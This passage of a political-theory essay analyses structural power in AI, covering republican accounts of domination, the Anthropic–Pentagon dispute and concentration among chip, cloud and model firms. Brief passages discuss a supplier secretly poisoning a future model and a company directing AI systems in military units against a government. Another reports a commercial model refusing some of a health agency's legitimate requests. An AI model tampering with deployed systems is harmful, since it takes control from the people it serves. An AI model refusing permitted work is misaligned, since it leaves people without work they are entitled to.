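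The rival accounts are easier to compare using three versions of one example. In the first, five companies sell equally good medical AI, and a hospital can switch between them in a weekend. In the second, only one company's model meets the hospital's needs, and that company means well. In the third, the same company must follow enforceable rules, customers can appeal to an independent tribunal, and outside auditors inspect the company. The table shows which cases count as domination under each account.

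| Account | Five interchangeable suppliers | One indispensable supplier, well-meaning owner | The same supplier under rules, appeal and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit | No, unless they would back one another | Yes | Some, unless the people affected share control of the rules |
| Lovett | No, because leaving is cheap | Yes | Little or none, whoever wrote the rules |
| McCammon | No, because none can impose much | Yes, because the owner alone decides | Much less, because others have a say |
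| Gourevitch and Roberts | Possibly, if the hospital can't do without all five | Yes, by the owner and perhaps the market | Less by the owner, but the market may still dominate |
| Gädeke and Hasan | Only if law or custom gives suppliers a higher standing | Probably, because the law backs the owner's right to refuse service | Depends on whether the rules treat users as equals |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the second case, because the owner's good intentions make no difference under any of them. They differ more about the five suppliers. If all five rent their chips from the same cloud company, the hospital may also have less choice than it appears to, because that company could raise everyone's costs or cut them all off. A regulator who counted only the firms selling medical AI would miss this dependence.

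Pettit and Lovett would judge the third case differently and recommend different reforms. Lovett's account favours easy exit and firm rules, such as requirements to export patient records in a standard format and give a year's notice of any withdrawal. A government could impose both without consulting patients. Pettit would also want patients and staff to be able to challenge decisions and influence the rules. Lazar's argument about small powers supports regular inspections, because a tribunal will hear only complaints that someone thinks worth making.

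Gourevitch's argument supports joint ownership. Hospitals that jointly owned their models and computers would not have to choose a private supplier for them, though they would still need to buy chips. Gädeke and Hasan would look at how the law and the medical profession treat the people affected. If a court always trusts the software over a patient who says it made a mistake, joint ownership will not help her much.

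Some of these reforms have drawbacks. A rule against sudden cut-offs would protect the hospital, but it would also protect a customer who used AI for mass surveillance, the way the Israeli intelligence unit used Microsoft's cloud. The rule would have to list acceptable reasons for cutting someone off and let an independent body judge whether one applied. A long notice period could also keep a dangerous model in use, so it would need an exception for safety.

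### Promises and audits

AI companies often restrain themselves by making public commitments. Anthropic had committed to pausing in certain circumstances even if its competitors did not, but it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports this and covers a statement by critics who cited the decision against the company.

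Anthropic may have had good reasons to release itself from the commitment, but republicans care that it could do so without anyone else's agreement. The people the commitment was supposed to protect had depended on Anthropic's will all along, much as a slave depends on the will of a kind owner. xAI's promise to publish its chatbot's instructions likewise lasts only as long as xAI wants it to.

Such promises have some value. Pettit allows that social norms and the fear of losing people's esteem can sometimes keep the powerful in check without a law. A public promise gives critics a definite standard to hold a company to, and customers or staff may leave if the company breaks it. This pressure comes from outside, so it is more than self-restraint. But it failed to preserve Anthropic's commitment, and it is likely to be weakest when a company is indispensable, because its customers have no alternative.

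Illinois, by contrast, became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). A developer cannot cancel this requirement on its own, which makes it an external check in both Pettit's and Lovett's sense. Because the audits are inspections, they don't depend on customers to report problems.

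However, the audits do not begin until 2028, and they address only part of the problem. A developer could pass an audit by testing its models carefully and still be free to double a hospital's bill. To prevent that, the state would need rules about prices and supply, and a tribunal that could enforce them.

People outside Illinois may also benefit from its audits, but they have no vote on the law and cannot stop the state from repealing it. Pettit would therefore see them as less secure than Illinois voters, while Lovett would care mainly about whether the law was public and effective.

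Leading states raise this problem more sharply, because they write the rules themselves. The American rules on chip exports are public, which on Lovett's account reduces domination, but officials still decide many licences case by case. The patients and staff of a foreign hospital that relies on those chips can't vote in American elections, so they lack the main protection that Pettit proposes for citizens against their own government. A treaty that limited the grounds for refusing a licence, with an independent body to hear appeals, would give them some protection. The United States would have to agree to the treaty and could probably withdraw from it later, so other countries would also need enough bargaining power to deter it from withdrawing.

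## Does force still decide in the end?

A law that limits what an AI supplier may do is useful only if someone can enforce it, and that may eventually mean sending police officers into a data centre. Sceptics of structural power therefore think that companies that control chips or models have power only while a government with soldiers lets them keep it.

This objection combines three claims:

- Market power exists only because states enforce property rights and contracts.
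- Force prevails whenever someone uses it.
- Force therefore explains everyday outcomes, such as what a hospital pays for its software.

Someone can accept that markets need enforcement, and that force wins when people use it, without accepting that force explains everyday outcomes.

### The law behind a bargain

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale made the classic case that markets rest on state coercion. He was answering defenders of free markets, who said that a worker who takes a badly paid job does so voluntarily. Hale argued that she needs food, other people own it, and the police will stop her if she takes it without paying. Unless she can grow her own, she has to choose between hunger and some employer's terms. The employer does not need to threaten her, because the state protects his property.

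Hale saw that workers can put pressure on employers too. The law forbids employers to force anyone to work for them, so workers can withhold their labour until they are paid more. Hale thought wages and prices resulted from this mutual pressure, and that each side's strength depended on what the law allowed it to withhold. He did not consider all coercion wrong. He argued that governments help determine who gets what even when they claim to leave the market alone.

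Suppose an AI company charges a hospital £1 million a year, and a rival with a copy of the model's trained parameters could provide the same service for £300,000. The company can charge £700,000 more because laws stop the rival from copying the parameters and the company's own staff from selling them. A government could take away much of the company's power by declining to enforce those laws.

Legal protection matters less where skill is scarce. If governments suspended every patent on advanced chips, few companies could make the chips. But TSMC's skill would not earn it much if anyone could enter its factories and take them. Strange agreed with Hale that economic power needs the state's protection.

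Hale's claim is therefore largely right, but it explains little about why some companies have more power than others. Gary and East Chicago were in the same state, and the law protected the steel companies' property in both, so that protection cannot explain why Gary took 13 years longer to control its pollution. Likewise, courts will enforce a hospital's contract whether the price is £1 million or £2 million. The price depends more on whether the hospital has a good alternative.

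### What force can settle

Strange agreed with the realists that force prevails in the last resort, calling this "undeniably true". But she thought that people seldom push a relationship that far, and that in many decisions force is only one of several important sources of power.

Strange's account of the Rhineland shows how the stronger side can lose. The treaty that ended the First World War had banned German troops from this part of Germany, and in 1936 Hitler sent them in. She thought France probably had the stronger forces at the time. But Britain and France disagreed about whether the treaty was worth defending, so neither resisted.

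Another of her examples better supports the sceptics. In both world wars, Allied warships stopped neutral merchant ships and seized any without a "navicert", a document certifying that the cargo was not bound for the enemy. Traders came to accept the paperwork as part of doing business. Force had created a structure that then worked mostly by routine until the Allies dismantled it after the war.

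Sceptics can argue that unused force often works this way, through people's expectations. Dahl's subtraction tests this by asking whether the outcome would have been different if nobody could have used force. A customer who pays her bill only because she fears the bailiffs would not pay if there were none, but a hospital that keeps its supplier because no other model reads scans as well would still keep it.

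Strange may also have conceded too much about force as the last resort. Force is better at stopping things than at producing them. Soldiers could stop a laboratory from training a model, but to get a better model they would need the researchers to do good work, and a soldier can't easily tell whether a researcher is really trying.

### Why governments hold back

Governments often give way to businesses, even though governments have police and businesses don't. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom argued that this happens because market economies leave investment and hiring to private companies. A government can forbid companies to do many things, but it usually has to persuade them to invest. If a new tax or pollution rule makes business less profitable, companies cut back, people lose their jobs and voters blame the government. Lindblom called this punishment automatic because companies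 need not intend it or even be thinking about politics. He compared the market to a prison for policy because ministers who expect the punishment may drop the reform.

Suppose a minister is considering a tax on data centres that would raise £200 million a year. The tax would also lead developers to build their next centres abroad, which would lose the government £300 million a year in other taxes. The police can help collect the tax from existing centres, but they cannot make developers build new ones.

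Lindblom's argument is rather general, since governments do tax and regulate businesses, some much more than others. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke examined one such difference in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). During the financial crisis of October 2008, both governments wanted all their large banks to accept public money, because if only the weak banks took it, investors would know which ones to avoid.

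US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept $125 billion between them. Wells Fargo and some of the others did not want the money. Paulson warned that the regulators would make the banks take it anyway, and all nine agreed that day. The British government could not get all of its large banks to accept state money. HSBC refused to take part, Barclays raised money from investors in the Middle East, and the state ended up with large stakes in the weaker banks.

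Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks made their money. The American banks depended on the American market and would have to keep dealing with its regulators. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so it could risk offending the British government. They count this as structural power that a bank used deliberately, whereas Lindblom had described the kind that works automatically.

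Both governments had police, courts and legislatures that could nationalise a bank, so a difference in force does not explain the outcome. The American regulators' legal authority did matter, but it worked because the banks could not afford to leave. By the same reasoning, an AI company that earns 3 per cent of its revenue in a country can defy that country's government more easily than one that earns 60 per cent there. The American government should therefore have unusually strong leverage over American AI companies, and in 2026 it tried to use that leverage against Anthropic.

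### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

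Anthropic allowed the department some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each target. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". It argued that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions.

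Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the exceptions.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that invoking the Act would have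 treated the company as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help them. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department.

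### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws, which led to two cases. Anthropic (2026) said in a brief that it was challenging one designation in Washington, while a California court had already suspended the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without giving the company a fair chance to respond. She found that the law behind the California designation concerned adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and did not allow Hegseth to order a general boycott. She doubted the official explanation partly because of an email that Under Secretary Emil Michael sent to Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael, whose memo had called Anthropic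 an unacceptable threat, wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that the financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of judges managing how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view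 that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

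The department can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain for now, but Lin's judgment bars the wider boycott and the ban across other agencies.

### Who needed whom

The department needed Claude in the short term. It had built the model into its systems, allowed up to six months to remove it, and insisted that Anthropic keep supplying it in the meantime. In the longer term, the department had other choices. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement suggests he was not bluffing.

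Anthropic could afford to lose the department's own business. Its agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year, but it estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. The estimate is Anthropic's own, though the government offered no evidence against it.

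The boycott might also have deprived Anthropic of its computers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military and also run Anthropic's models. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. In court the government defended a much narrower measure, which excluded Anthropic only from contracts for national security systems.

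Lin's judgment distinguishes the government's "contractual power" from its "sovereign power". Any customer can stop buying a product, which on most accounts is not coercion, but only a government can order a supplier's other customers to stop buying too. Since Anthropic was entitled to deal with those customers and had been doing so, Hegseth's ultimatum was a threat by either of Nozick's standards.

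Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of coercion too, saying it had tried to "strong-arm" the military. The accusation would be stronger if the department had lacked an alternative, or if Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude mid-operation. Amodei had instead offered to help with a transition. Still, the department had reason not to want a private company deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

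### What the threats achieved

The department wanted Claude without the two exceptions, and so far its threats have not secured that. Bachrach and Baratz would say that the department admitted defeat when it carried out the threats. The threats may have worked better on others. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a government contract. Other AI companies may have accepted "all lawful uses" because they feared similar treatment or because they had no objection.

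The dispute gives more support to Hale's claim that market power depends on the state than to the other two claims about force. The president and Hegseth put billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue at risk in one afternoon. Anthropic's main protection also came from the state, whose judges could enforce its rights to speak and do business.

The dispute did not test whether force prevails, because nobody used it. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have come closest to using force. The government might have obtained the existing model that way, but it would still have needed Anthropic's engineers to make the next one.

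Little here supports the claim that force explains everyday outcomes. The contractors who reconsidered their dealings with Anthropic had more reason to fear losing government business than to fear soldiers. The government was using their dependence on it as a customer, much as a dominant company might. The executive branch also complied with a judge's order for more than five months, even though it commands the army and the federal police and the judge does not. If it complied because disobeying would have lost it support, as a sceptic could say, then something other than force still explains its compliance.

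### When the army relies on a supplier

In all of this, the government could count on its own soldiers and police to obey. It could count on them less if they could not work without a private company's AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the American military used such tools in that war, with people making the final decisions. How much this reliance matters depends largely on whether the supplier can only refuse its services or can also direct the systems it has supplied.

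A supplier can refuse in several ways:

- If the model runs on its own computers, it can switch the service off at once, as Microsoft did with some of the services an Israeli intelligence unit used.
- If the customer runs its own copy, the supplier can decline to provide the next version.
- It can train the model to turn down certain requests.

Anthropic could not switch Claude off for the department. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, it also could not alter the copies on military systems or see what the department asked them. It could enforce its two exceptions only by going to court or ending the contract. Its main leverage over the department was the next model. Axios reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, stressed at the May hearing that the military would need a very different model within three months.

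A model with built-in refusals can turn down a request without anyone at the company making a decision. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model could likewise refuse a police force that asked it to compile a list of peaceful protesters.

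A supplier that can direct military systems is much more dangerous. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour in the middle of a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the models in use, the government said its real concern was that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. That is possible in principle, and tests before deployment might miss it. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. It argued that Anthropic was different because the department could not trust the company.

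This suggests that the "all lawful uses" clause would not have solved the problem. It limits a supplier's right to refuse, but a supplier that signed it could still tamper with its next model. A government worried about tampering would do better to inspect each model and control how its forces install it, whatever the supplier thinks of government policy.

Suppose an army has 100 equally strong units, and 60 of them cannot fight without one company's AI. If the company refuses to serve them, the army still has 40 units and the company has none, so the government can arrest the company's directors. If the company can instead direct the AI systems in those 60 units, it has 60 units against the government's 40. Force might still decide the outcome, but the company would have more of it. The company would also no longer need the state to protect its property, so Hale's claim would not apply.

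In 1741 the philosopher David Hume observed that even a tyrant depends on opinion, because he has to persuade his guards to obey him. If machines replaced many of the guards, a ruler would have fewer people to persuade. But he would need the cooperation of the people who maintained and updated the machines. In a country that buys its AI abroad, those people might answer to another government.

Using several suppliers would reduce the danger. If two companies each supplied 30 of the army's 60 dependent units, a company that turned its systems against the government would control 30 units against the government's 70. This works only if the companies are independent of each other. If both had built their systems on the same underlying model, anyone who could tamper with that model might still direct all 60.

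## How much structural power do AI leaders hold today?

Market share alone does not show that an AI leader has power over anyone, though writers on AI and power often quote it to describe how far others depend on these leaders. A company that sells 90 per cent of the world's transcription software might have almost no power over its customers, because they could switch to an equally good rival in an afternoon. If hospitals would need two years to replace a supplier, it might be able to dictate terms to them even if it supplied only 5 per cent of hospitals.

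### Measuring power that nobody uses

Unused power is hard to observe, so researchers often start with indicators of dependence. They can ask how much a customer buys from one supplier, how long it would take to replace that supplier, and how far the supplier's price exceeds its costs. These indicators are available before any dispute, but they show only what a supplier might be able to do.

Dependence can also be mutual. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, notes that four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since 2024. These customers may badly need Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia would lose about a tenth of its data-centre revenue if one of them left.

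Comparisons between places come closer to showing an effect, as Crenson's study of two steel cities did for US Steel and the study of bank bailouts did for HSBC. Comparing customers might work similarly for chips. If Nvidia charged less to cloud companies that design their own chips than to those that don't, having an alternative to Nvidia would probably be part of the reason, though those companies may also buy more, which could lower their price. Good comparisons are hard to find because companies keep such prices secret and nearly every country buys from the same few chip makers.

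Researchers can also look for cases where the powerful party lost. If a company spends heavily to stop a law and the law passes anyway, its power was limited on that subject at that time. But counting only defeats would make a company look weak if it lost one public fight after keeping ten other bills from being drafted.

### Tracing three popular figures

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, warn that uneven access to hardware could help a few people or organisations disempower everyone else. Their 2026 essay gives three figures to show how concentrated the hardware already is:

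- Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026.
- TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

The Nvidia figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. It measures chips by both price and computing power, and a company's share can differ greatly between the two. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November.

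Prices could explain much of the gap. If Nvidia sold 60 units of computing power at $3 each and its rivals supplied 40 units at $1 each, Nvidia would have 60 per cent of the computing power but 82 per cent of the money ($180 out of $220). Epoch AI has valued Google's chips at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, which includes no profit for Google, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes a large profit for Nvidia. The 83 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable guide to who earns the money, but it exaggerates how much computing the world would lose without Nvidia.

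*TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (News Made Clear, 2026) traces the TSMC figure to April 2024, when the US Department of Commerce said that TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips (chips that process information rather than store it).

A similar figure that circulated earlier was for chipmaking capacity by location. BCG, a consulting firm, reported that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make chips below 10 nanometres, a label for the newer generations, and that South Korea had the other 8 per cent. Tom's Hardware, using industry figures for 2022, puts South Korea's share at 31 per cent, which leaves 69 per cent for Taiwan. The shares depend on the year and on which chips count as advanced.

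More recent figures cover all contract chipmaking, the manufacture of chips designed by other companies. News Made Clear cites an estimate that TSMC took 75 per cent of the revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A different research firm put its share at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It matters more for AI that TSMC makes the advanced wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) that Epoch AI tracks for the leading AI chip designers.

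The claim about cloud companies seems to contain a mistake. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, not three, owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Meta owned roughly 10 per cent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That leaves about 61 per cent for the other four, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google together owned less than two-thirds.

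The industry still looks uncompetitive after these corrections, but who seems to have power over whom changes, because Meta uses its chips mainly for its own products and has no cloud business for renting them out.

### What studies of companies and states have found

Srivastava and Bullock turn Lukes's three faces of power into categories for studying AI. Instrumental power is direct influence, such as lobbying a minister. Structural power comes from an advantageous position, as when a company's market share lets it set the agenda or makes it "too big to fail". Discursive power shapes what people want and how they see themselves. Srivastava and Bullock look for all three in violence, markets and rights, and apply them to governments as well as companies. Their "structural power" is broader than Strange's in that it includes a government's improved surveillance of its own population, which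 Mann would call infrastructural power.

Srivastava and Bullock expect instrumental power to be the easiest to observe. An investigator can add up a company's campaign spending but can hardly measure its influence on people's identities. A study that relied on lobbying records would therefore find power mainly where companies lobby. Srivastava and Bullock offer examples rather than measurements, and some of the examples are things governments and companies might do in future.

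Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) among research on big technology companies' growing power and how states have responded. They object that such research often treats companies and states as rivals in a contest only one side can win. In their scheme, each side can strengthen or weaken the other. A state can subsidise an AI company or fine it, and a company can help a state watch its citizens or refuse to hand over data. They illustrate these relationships with cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia.

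The scheme fits the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War fairly well, since each had strengthened the other before they fell out. Singh and Reuel leave out cases in which neither side affects the other, so their scheme cannot be used to show that a company has little power. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether companies weaken states on purpose. One of their examples is Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024 and where they suggest AI companies could discourage strict oversight by threatening to leave. That is plausible, but the figure covers a whole industry, including firms with no reason to leave. Better evidence would be a rule that Singapore dropped because it feared a particular company would move.

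### A seat at the G7

Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the 2026 G7 summit in France. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda writes in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* that the executives "were treated like peers". He argues that if executives who represent only themselves and their investors sit as equals with elected leaders, everyone else has less power.

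The invitation is good evidence that governments consider these companies important, but weaker evidence of power, because the executives may not have changed anything the leaders decided. Early drafts of the summit's agreements might show whether they did. The leaders also controlled the guest list. Mukunda accepts that the executives were there by invitation, but worries that they might one day do the inviting.

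Mukunda's other example is a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the race, yet the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Companies and executives supported different candidates, so some of the money probably cancelled out. Mukunda thinks the spending still worked as a warning, because every politician now knows what they might face if they oppose the industry.

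If he is right, legislators should become less willing to propose AI laws. So far, however, several states have passed such laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois has added a requirement for independent audits.

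The industry may have had more success in keeping the laws mild. US Steel had a similar influence on Gary's pollution rules. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. But legislators might have chosen a low fine for reasons other than company influence.

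### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

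Lindblom would have expected many of these towns to accept the data centres, because a community that turns away investment usually ends up worse off. The voters may have thought that accepting would hurt them more. A steelworks employed much of Gary, but a data centre needs few staff after construction, so its owner has less to threaten a town with. The higher electricity bills also give residents a reason to object every month.

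The results still overstate how weak the companies are. People vote on a data centre only where somebody got it onto the ballot, so the 41 measures leave out towns where officials approved one quietly or opponents never organised. A company that loses in one town can also try another. The votes would limit the industry as a whole if they spread to most places with enough land and electricity, or if state governments took up the same cause.

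### Chip makers

Nvidia's prices suggest that it has considerable power over its customers. An August 2026 article on the Chinese news site Huxiu puts the price of one of Nvidia's best AI chips at about $30,000 and the company's profit margin at 75 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for its closest competitor. If Nvidia's margin applies to this chip, the chip costs the company about $7,500, and it would sell for about $16,700 at the competitor's margin. Customers pay the extra $13,300 partly because Nvidia's chips and software are better and partly because they can't get enough chips elsewhere.

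Some of these customers are building alternatives. Google designs its own chips, and the total computing power of those delivered doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals were winning customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. But Huxiu reports that the large cloud companies still depend heavily on Nvidia. Nvidia can charge them high prices and decide who gets scarce chips first, though that power will probably shrink as the cloud companies' own chips improve.

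TSMC's position is stronger than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's main American rivals use its factories too. A cloud company that replaces its Nvidia chips with Google's still depends on TSMC. TSMC seems aware of this. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites industry sources who noticed the company's chairman asserting its bargaining power more openly on an October call with investors.

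TSMC could raise the cost of AI almost everywhere, or decide whose chips to make first when there are too many orders. It has less freedom to choose whom it supplies. It relies on American technology and customers, so it has to follow American export rules, and its most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims.

### Cloud companies

Four companies account for much of the spending on data centres. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists their planned capital spending for 2026 as about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together, that is as much as $740 billion. Few newcomers could match this spending, but it also makes the companies more dependent on their customers, because they have to pay for their data centres even if customers don't use them.

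AI developers are among the most important of those customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner and explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, which have also invested in it, and Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's. If Google raised its prices or gave its own researchers priority, it could slow Anthropic down without threatening it.

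Developers have responded by using more suppliers. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its existing suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, another competitor. Epoch AI puts the price of this and part of a second site at up to $15 billion a year. A developer can therefore find compute outside the usual cloud companies, but it may have to pay heavily for it. Compute was scarce enough that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year.

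Smaller customers have less choice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained in 2025 that cloud companies were automatically adding AI features to business software and raising the price. Google did this with Workspace, its package of email and office programs. A firm that had built its work around Workspace could either pay for features it hadn't asked for or go through the trouble of leaving. This is the same kind of structural power the hospital faced when its supplier changed the terms for everyone.

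The institute also called the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", because AI companies were losing money on every user. That argument now looks only partly right. Demand is real, since Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. But higher revenue doesn't mean AI companies are profitable, and a cloud company that has borrowed to build for AI developers would be in trouble if those developers stopped growing. For now, the large cloud companies have strong power over developers and ordinary businesses but much less over each other.

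### Model developers

More than a billion people use AI, and a few developers serve most of them. But user numbers are a poor measure of dependence. If two chatbots have 600 million users each and 400 million people use both, they reach 800 million people in total. Only half of those people rely on a single chatbot, and many of them could switch in a minute. A hospital that has rebuilt its records around one model counts as a single customer but would find switching far harder.

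OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used between 10 and 15 per cent. Other uses include recommending posts and advertisements, running open-weight models, and research in fields such as biology.

The leading developers compete closely, and open-weight models are only months behind them, which limits what any one developer can demand. If a company doubled its price for summarising documents, most customers would switch to another model that was good enough. It has more power over customers who need the best model, such as some who defend against cyberattacks, because being even a few months behind could harm them.

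The developers' position may strengthen. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and add to it faster than the rest of the world, so that their share grows by a third each year. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the two companies would have to find the money and the chips. If they did, a smaller developer might be unable to afford to rent enough compute to compete.

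A leading developer currently has a lot of power over some of its customers but little over the market as a whole. It also influences governments, though how much is hard to measure, and the state laws show that a developer can lose policy disputes.

### The United States

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The five large American companies own a similar share, 71 per cent, but some of their chips are in other countries, and foreign companies own some of the chips in the United States. Neither figure includes all the chips that Washington can influence, because its export rules also apply to foreign data centres that nobody in America owns.

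The American government has the most power over countries that want advanced AI but can't build it themselves. *AI’s Political Impact* warns that developing countries' access to AI infrastructure depends on geopolitics, and that trying to become self-sufficient is expensive and doesn't always work. It gives the example of a minister who must choose between buying from a few leading countries, which is quick but creates dependence, and building her own country's chips, models and data centres. Most governments could not afford to build their own, so Washington can attach conditions to sales.

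The United States also depends on others, especially Taiwan. In 2024, NIST announced that the Commerce Department had proposed to give TSMC up to $6.6 billion towards factories in Arizona, an inducement to a company the government could not simply order to move. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), from the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, forecast that the American share of advanced chipmaking capacity would rise from zero in 2022 to 28 per cent by 2032. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan would still have 47 per cent.

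The United States therefore has by far the most structural power over AI of any state. It can deny chips to others more easily than it can make them for itself, which means much of its power depends on the cooperation of Taiwan and a few other allies. Its power at home is incomplete despite its resources, since it has not yet got Anthropic to drop the company's two exceptions.

### China

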